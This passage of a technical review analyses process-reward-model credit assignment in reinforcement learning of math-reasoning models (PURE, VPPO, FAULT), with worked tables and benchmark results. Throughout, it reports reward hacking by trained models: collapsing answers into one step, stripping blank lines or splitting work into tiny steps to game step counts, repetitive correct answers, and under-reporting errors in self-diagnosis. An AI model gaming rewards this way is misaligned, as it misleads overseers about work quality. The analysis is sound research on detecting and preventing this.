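PURE's second failure came from a step-level baseline. For answer $i$ with $n_i$ steps, let $r^*_{i,j}$ be the transformed score of step $j$ and $R_i$ the total of these scores, which is the soft minimum. Without discounting, the process part of the advantage at step $t$ is

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j=t}^{n_i} \big(r^*_{i,j} - b_i\big), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{R_k}{n_k}.$$

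The baseline $b_i$ is the average transformed score per step in the other answers. The formula subtracts it once for every remaining step, so the first step has an advantage of $R_i - n_i b_i$. Suppose a group has two answers, and every step in both answers scores 0.8.

| | Answer with 2 steps | Answer with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average transformed score per step | 0.4 | 0.08 |
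| Baseline, taken from the other answer | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of the first step | 0.8 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.64 | 0.8 − 10 × 0.4 = −3.2 |

The answers have the same minimum score, yet the update strongly favours the shorter one. A valid baseline must not depend on what the model writes next, but the amount subtracted here depends on how many more steps it writes. If both soft minima were −0.6, the bias would reverse, with advantages of −0.48 for the short answer and +2.4 for the long one. The update therefore starts to favour fewer steps once the PRM scores most of the model's work positively.

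*Logs of PURE* records that this run converged to one step per answer, and that the step had far too many tokens. In a published example, the model had to find a median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It chose coordinates for the corners that made two sides the wrong length, and it answered √545 instead of 30. The solution had no blank lines to separate steps, so the PRM gave it a single score.

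Using the sum could have prevented this failure. Both answers in the table would average 0.8 per step, the baseline would be 0.8, and every advantage would be 0. The step-level baseline suits a total that grows with the number of steps, and the minimum doesn't grow that way. Cheng and colleagues kept the minimum and switched to the token-level baseline, which subtracts the same amount from every return in an answer.

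### Right answers that repeat themselves

The third failure occurred when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on both kinds of reward and doubled the step scores. They tracked how often answers reached the length limit and measured repetition by the overlap between different parts of the same answer. Up to update 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training remained stable. At update 361, some answers that the program marked as right also became highly repetitive or reached the limit. By update 365, accuracy had collapsed.

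Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding repetitive right answers caused the collapse. Every token of a right answer shares the credit from the answer check, including the repeated text. But the evidence is mostly the order of events in one run. Giving these answers a reward of 0 instead of 1 did not help much, and training still collapsed. They think this happened because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the overlap measure missed.

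The minimum could not have prevented this repetition, because repeating a correct statement leaves the lowest score unchanged. The sum would have made it worse by rewarding each repeated step. To discourage repetition, training needs a length penalty or a PRM that gives low scores to steps that add nothing. Cheng and colleagues note that their PRM's training data did not include such patterns.

### One wrong score can decide the return

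*VeriGate* argues that when step scores are combined into one reward, a single biased score can distort the reward for the whole solution. The minimum is especially sensitive to scores that are too low. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects each correct step with a probability of 2 percent, independently of the other steps. A flawless solution with $n$ steps then has at least one wrongly rejected step with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The last column assumes that correct steps normally score 0.8 and wrongly rejected ones score −0.6.

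| Steps in a flawless solution | Chance of a false alarm (%) | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 64 | −0.09 |
| 200 | 98 | −0.58 |

Comparing answers to the same problem removes the part of this penalty that all the answers share. But if a group contains solutions of 5 and 50 steps, the short ones receive 0.76 more reward on average, about three quarters of the reward for a right answer. A model can get this extra reward by leaving out work, or by removing blank lines so that the same text counts as fewer steps.

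False alarms are probably not independent. A PRM that scores one piece of notation wrongly may give a low score to every step that uses it, and then the risk grows more slowly with length. But the minimum can fall with length even without outright false alarms. If the scores of correct steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, the lowest of 5 scores averages 0.68 and the lowest of 50 averages 0.58.

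False alarms appear to be common. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a strong PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it rejected a correct step before the first real mistake in 11 percent of the solutions. *VeriGate* found that many correct solutions to hard problems got low scores, but it measured the product of the step scores, which is more sensitive to the number of steps than the minimum is.

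Mistakes that a PRM misses are less of a problem for the minimum. If three steps depend on a wrong number and the PRM has an independent 60 percent chance of rejecting each, it rejects at least one 94 percent of the time, and a single rejection lowers the minimum.

### Credit stops at the worst step

PURE gives no credit to steps after the worst one, so if the worst step is the second of fifty, the scores of the 48 later steps have no direct effect on the update.

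Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that, on average, the steps before the first mistake made up 34 percent of the solution. If the first mistake is also the worst step, training on the minimum ignores the quality of most of a typical wrong solution. This matters little if the later steps only carry the error forward. But a second, unrelated mistake is not penalized until the model stops making the first, and good work after the first mistake is not rewarded.

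Training on the minimum puts too much blame on the steps before the worst one. In 88 percent of the solutions that Liu and colleagues examined, at least one correct step came before the first mistake. The worst step can also come after the first mistake, as in the complex-number solution, where a step between two errors had a score of 0.70 but a return of −0.70.

### Mistakes that the model corrects

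Reasoning models often backtrack when an approach runs into a problem. Suppose the model in the counting example follows its wrong third step with a correction, "Those are the multiples of 10, and there are 10 of them", and then reaches the right answer, 60. If the last two steps score 0.9 each, the minimum is still −0.6. PURE's rule gives the first three steps a return of −0.6 and the correction a return of 0. The step scores therefore give this solution no advantage over the one that ended in 56, and only an answer check can distinguish the two.

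The sum does reward the correction, raising the total from 1.8 to 2.7. But it would also reward a deliberate mistake followed by a correction, because −0.6 + 0.9 is positive.

When a model abandons a mistaken step, training on the minimum penalizes the sound steps before it as well as the mistake itself. Penalizing the mistake can be justified, since avoiding a mistake is better than correcting it, but a long search almost always contains a failed attempt. If all eight answers to a problem contain one, their minimums mainly reflect how low the PRM scored the failed attempts, not how well the model recovered.

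Under the definition of an error in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, one mistake makes every continuation wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. One set had no mistakes. The other had mistakes that the model later corrected, so the definition fails for it. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions in each set as correct.

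| PRM | No mistakes (%) | Corrected mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |

Yang and colleagues responded with two labelling rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. A language model applied these rules to label training data for a new PRM. On a test of individual steps from long solutions, the new PRM had an F1 score of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the best alternative.

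These labels credit the correction, but the abandoned step remains incorrect, so the minimum would be low. When choosing among solutions, Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the score of the last step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) is even stricter on abandoned steps and uses a language model to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. This corrects a weakness of Monte Carlo labels, but a PRM that learns to recognise these flaws would make the minimum harsher on self-correcting solutions. More accurate step scores therefore cannot solve this problem unless the rule for combining them also excludes abandoned work.

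### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first mistake in answers that the answer check has already rejected. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives every token in a right answer a return of 1. Tokens in a wrong answer get 0.5 before the first mistake and 0 from the mistake onwards. VPPO then averages the returns within each answer, averages those results across the group, and subtracts this group mean from each token's return.

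Suppose a group has four answers, and each wrong one resembles the counting example, with two correct steps followed by three faulty ones of the same length. The advantages are as follows.

| Right answers in the group | Tokens of right answers | Steps 1–2 of wrong answers | Steps 3–5 of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | none | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

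The model can learn even when every answer is wrong, and the correct opening steps always fare better than the faulty ones. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues set any negative advantage on the opening steps to 0.

To show that these openings are useful, the paper reports results from a model that continued from them on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. On eight problems, at least one continuation succeeded after all 32 ordinary attempts had failed. But the comparison is uneven because the model made 32 attempts from each opening, so a problem with 32 failed solutions could get up to 1,024 new attempts.

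False alarms do less harm here than under the minimum. The PRM scores only solutions with wrong answers, so it cannot penalise a flawless solution that reaches the known answer. In a wrong answer, a false alarm only shortens the part that earns credit. Liu and colleagues therefore chose a strict threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the PRM placed the first mistake too early in 25 percent of ProcessBench solutions and too late in 7 percent. When a solution corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer, the method does not penalise the mistake, but it does reinforce it along with the correction.

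VPPO has its own form of reward hacking. It identifies steps by written markers such as "Step 3", and the model learned to split its work into many small steps, which put more text before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no credit to the last part of the text before the mistake, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this length may not suit other settings.

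The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks. One comparison method adds the mean step score to the answer reward. The other, RTS, gives a wrong answer a single reward that rises with the share of its steps that come before the first mistake.

| Model | GRPO | Mean step score added | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
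| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO improved on GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, but about two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain came from one competition. The comparison with RTS is also less informative than it looks. At the settings Liu and colleagues report, RTS's formula gives any wrong answer less than 0.0001, so it could have little effect except in groups where every answer was wrong. None of these methods used the minimum. The answers were at most 4,096 tokens long, and Qwen3-4B ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the results do not cover long solutions with many corrections.

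### Softer minima and better scorers

A higher temperature makes the soft minimum less sensitive to one wrong score. If nine steps score 0.8 and the PRM wrongly gives the tenth −0.2, the soft minimum is −0.20 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.57 at $T = 1$. But the higher temperature would raise the soft minimum just as much if the tenth step were a real mistake with the same score.

A softer minimum also helps when a solution has more than one mistake. Suppose two mistakes score −0.6 and −0.5 and the other steps score much higher. At $T = 0.1$, the mistake scoring −0.5 gets 27 percent of the weight, while at $T = 0.01$ it gets almost none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes the same trade-off in training PRMs, where too low a temperature gives other faulty steps too little signal.

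Cheng and colleagues consider generative PRMs, which write out their reasoning before giving a score, more promising. Such a PRM could identify empty or repetitive replies even if its training labels covered only mathematical mistakes. However, Rahman and colleagues' generative PRM gave perfect scores to solutions that ended with an unrelated, easier problem, so written reasoning alone does not prevent reward hacking.

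Cheng and colleagues also recommend retraining the PRM alongside the model, because the model's answers change during training and may stop resembling those the PRM learned from. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with agents in simulated households and online shops. The model that acts also diagnoses its finished attempts. It identifies each error and the step where it occurred, and quotes from that step. A program then checks the quotation. Training on the task rewards excludes the diagnoses, because the model could otherwise learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

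The method, FAULT, then estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure. Error types with no such association carry no penalty, so mistakes the agent usually recovers from need not lower its reward. The penalty depends on errors per step, which avoids favouring short attempts just because they contain fewer errors. It is also capped so that no successful attempt can score below a failed one. These choices address several weaknesses of the minimum, although Zhu and colleagues did not compare FAULT with it.

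FAULT did better than GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken in similar situations, on household tasks but worse on shorter tasks that required searching for answers to questions. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, training with FAULT led to 91.0 percent of household tasks being completed, compared with 80.6 percent for GiGPO. On the search tasks, FAULT scored 43.8 percent and GiGPO 46.5 percent.
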